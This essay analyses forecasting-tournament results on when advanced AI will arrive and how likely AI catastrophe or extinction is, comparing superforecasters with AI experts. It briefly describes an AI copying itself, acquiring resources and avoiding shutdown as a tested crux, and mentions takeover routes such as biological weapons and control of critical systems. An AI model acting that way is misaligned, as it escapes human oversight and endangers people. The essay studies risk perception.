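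Hadshar also ran the model with the extremes of the superforecasters' ranges. The most favourable combination gave a 32% chance by 2050 and the least favourable gave 7%. The most favourable combination for all experts gave 51%, slightly above Cotra's figure. Hadshar treats each pair of extremes as a 90% interval, but it probably covers more than 90%, because each run combines three 1-in-20 outcomes (cheap hardware, high spending and efficient algorithms, or their opposites) that will seldom occur together unless they have a common cause.

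These results differ from the participants' own views on TAI. The XPT did not ask how much compute TAI would require, which is the most important input in Cotra's model. If the requirement is low enough, even the superforecasters' spending forecasts are compatible with TAI arriving very soon. FRI judged from the teams' discussions that most participants would have rejected the models' assumptions. When FRI asked them directly, they gave TAI by 2070 a far lower chance, 3.75% among superforecasters and 16% among all experts.

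The participants might also have changed their spending forecasts if they had accepted the rest of either model. Anyone who thought that a few billion dollars of compute could transform the world economy would presumably have expected some company or government to spend that much.

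## Forecasts of advanced AI, and the gap on catastrophic risk

FRI also asked participants directly when advanced AI would arrive. One question left the judgment to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of AI that surpasses people. Forecasters gave the chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, by three dates. Hadshar reports these medians:

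| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The typical forecaster in every group expected AGI this century. The groups differed mostly over how likely it was before 2050.

A second question asked when a single, publicly known AI system would meet four criteria:

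- reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a person;
- high competency at answering questions across diverse fields of expertise;
- high competency on the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises;
- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

The median date was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among the nine AI domain experts who answered. The typical superforecaster's 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120, and the typical AI domain expert's from 2029 to 2100.

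In late 2026 the second and third criteria are no longer very hard to meet. GPT-4 was already close to expert level on MMLU in 2023, and current models can easily solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty. The other two criteria depend on someone running the tests. A two-hour adversarial Turing test takes a lot of judges' time, and the developers of leading models gain little by showing how fast a model learns a 1984 video game. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute still listed the question among those to watch for in 2030. Because one system has to meet all four criteria, the question could stay open long after AI has become more capable than the criteria require. If someone demonstrates such a system before 2029, the date will be earlier than both groups' 90% ranges.

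The teams' written reasons suggest that much of the disagreement was about how far back to look. On one team, the members who expected advanced AI within a decade extrapolated from models released in the previous year or two. Their teammates pointed to about 75 years of AI research and the many optimistic predictions that had failed. Some participants thought existing methods would be enough if developers used more compute and data, while others expected to need a fundamental breakthrough. One team warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

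Not all forecasters with good records expected AGI to arrive late. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record in public contests, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, while the superforecasters gave it 1%. Samotsvety published its forecast in January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but it used a strict definition of AGI, which required the AI to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts.

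### How far the answers moved with the wording

FRI ran a closing survey after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. Participants were not paid for accuracy and did not discuss their answers. In the survey, AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world about as profoundly as that would. TAI meant a year in which world GDP was more than 15% above its previous annual high.

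| Survey question | Superforecasters (78) | All experts (58–59) | AI domain experts (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| World GDP above 115% of its previous high in some year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The survey answers on AGI are roughly a third of what the tournament forecasts imply. Tournament participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050 and by 2100, and a straight line between those forecasts gives about 42% by 2070 for superforecasters and 62% for AI domain experts. Part of the difference is probably due to the definition, since Bostrom could affirm that AGI exists long before it is cheap enough to replace human workers.

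The last two rows cover the same event, since FRI defined TAI as the event in the last row, but the last row allows 30 more years for it to happen. Its probability must therefore be at least as high, yet all three medians are lower. This could not have happened if the same people had answered both questions consistently. Some of them presumably reacted to the phrase "transformative AI" rather than to its definition.

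The forecasts also depended on who answered. FRI had also asked the GDP question in the tournament, where the superforecasters' median was 2.75%, almost the same as in the survey. But the AI domain experts' median was 25% among the five who answered in the tournament and 5% among the 23 who answered in the survey. Some of the five may have changed their minds or taken less care the second time, but the simplest explanation is that they were unusually confident about AI. The Bostrom forecasts also came from only five AI domain experts, quite possibly the same ones, so their 9%, 46% and 87% may be well above what the tournament's AI experts as a whole believed.

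### The risk forecasts

The risk forecasts have a firmer basis, because far more AI domain experts answered. Hadshar gives medians from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI domain experts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
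| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people survive) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe. But when FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when FRI asked them, in the closing survey, to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI risk as underfunded at current spending levels.

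Participants with low forecasts argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places, humans would defend themselves, and governments would keep AI away from critical systems. Those with high forecasts replied that an AI could use many methods, including biological weapons, and might need to succeed only once. They also expected companies to let AI control critical systems because doing so would be more efficient, and thought safety research was falling behind.

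### Did the groups agree more about progress than about risk?

After the tournament, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues wrote in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. They gave the example of the Mathematical Olympiad, where the experts expected the first AI gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. This five-year gap cannot be compared directly with a gap in probabilities of extinction, though it may look small.

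Odds ratios allow a fairer comparison. For extinction by 2100, the AI domain experts' 3% is odds of 0.0309 (0.03/0.97) and the superforecasters' 0.38% is odds of 0.0038, so the odds ratio is 8.1. The table also gives odds ratios for the other forecasts, including the probabilities that the groups gave to the observed results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad.

| Forecast | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio |
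|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.02 | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 1.1 | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3 | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| AGI by 2030 (Bostrom) | 8 | 9.8 |
| AGI by 2050 (Bostrom) | 25.5 | 3.3 |
| AGI by 2100 (Bostrom) | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| The four resolved benchmark and Olympiad questions | 6 to 23 | 2.7 to 4.3 |

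Measured by odds ratio, the statement mostly holds. For any given year, the groups were further apart on extinction and catastrophe than on AGI, and they were closer on the four resolved questions than on any of the risks. The exception is AGI by 2030, where the ratio is higher than for extinction or catastrophe by 2100. But that ratio, 9.8, depends on the 9% median of the five AI domain experts. With the all-experts median of 3%, it drops to 3.1.

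In percentage points, the order is nearly reversed. The groups were 18 points apart on MMLU and less than 3 points apart on extinction by 2100. The odds ratio measures how much evidence it would take to move one group to the other's view. To reach the experts' figure for extinction by 2100, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely to appear if extinction was coming as if it was not. The gap in points is more useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing a loss, when that decision is based on the loss's probability multiplied by its size.

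The ratio of 200 for extinction by 2030 deserves little weight because it compares two very small probabilities, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in a million. People's estimates of such small chances can depend heavily on how the question is asked. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed views on the subject.

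FRI also said in its announcement that experts and superforecasters differed more on AI risk, in percentage points, than on other risks such as nuclear war. In its full report, FRI found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators, but this finding compared the participants most and least worried about AI, regardless of which group they belonged to.

Karger and colleagues also reported that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggested that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. That may be right, but a more charitable explanation is that someone who expects a catastrophe in the 2060s, from AI that does not yet exist, has no particular reason to make an unusual forecast about a reading test in 2024.

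### Do views on progress explain views on risk?

If the experts were more worried only because they expected AGI sooner, the gap in risk should disappear once both groups assume that AGI arrives by a given date. FRI tested this in the closing survey by asking for the chance of extinction if AGI, or TAI, had arrived by 2070:

| Chance of AI extinction | Superforecasters | AI domain experts | Odds ratio |
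|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9.0 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| By 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.1 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.4 |

(The first row differs from the earlier risk table because it includes only people who took the survey.)

The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed AGI by 2070, so their late dates for AGI partly explain their low estimates. But even then they put the risk of extinction at 1%, half of what the AI domain experts gave without assuming AGI. Most of the gap must therefore come from different expectations about what would happen after AGI arrived. The gap narrowed more when the groups assumed TAI, mainly because the experts thought a world with TAI was less dangerous than one with AGI.

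The groups were also much closer on extinction by 2200 than by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters tripled their estimate when FRI extended the horizon from 2100 to 2200, while the experts raised theirs only from 6% to 7%. Much of the disagreement about 2100 therefore seems to be about how soon after AGI the danger would come.

Accuracy on the resolved questions does not show whose risk estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found near-zero correlations, none statistically significant, between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because many of the resolved questions barely separated good forecasters from bad ones. A commenter on FRI's announcement said that several of the most successful forecasters in the blogger Scott Alexander's yearly contest, including Samotsvety,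 gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. The commenter conceded that the sample was tiny and easy to cherry-pick.

By contrast, the participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measured how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower risks. Among the AI domain experts, the top fifth had a median forecast of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for the whole group, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years.

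### Would a better debate have closed the gap?

Several participants and readers blamed the lack of agreement on the quality of the discussion. Peter McCluskey, a participant, wrote that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022", because he had forgotten that intelligent people could think otherwise. Damien Laird, another participant, recalled that his team commented and messaged less as the months went by. Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction before, and doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other questions.

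FRI tested these complaints in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held about 35 moderated one-to-one video calls.

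Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

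The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers should change people's minds about the risk. They and the researchers proposed about 250, and FRI collected forecasts on the best 33. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI used these estimates to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the concerned participants would become less worried if none did.

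Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The effect is small partly because a forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 1%. FRI also did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, which might move them much further than any single one.

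Progress in AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were mostly poor cruxes. The groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were similar, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, of some very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery.

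The two groups based their forecasts on different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group reasoned from what had happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. A commenter on FRI's summary objected that the concerned group may have had to rely on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggested it was wrong too.

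The study makes it hard to attribute the XPT's result simply to too little discussion. Each side could summarise most of the other's arguments, and more than half of each group said they were satisfied with the other. But FRI had chosen people with firm and opposite views, who may be harder to persuade than the average XPT participant. The skeptics' summary also omitted the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival would itself require many things to go right.
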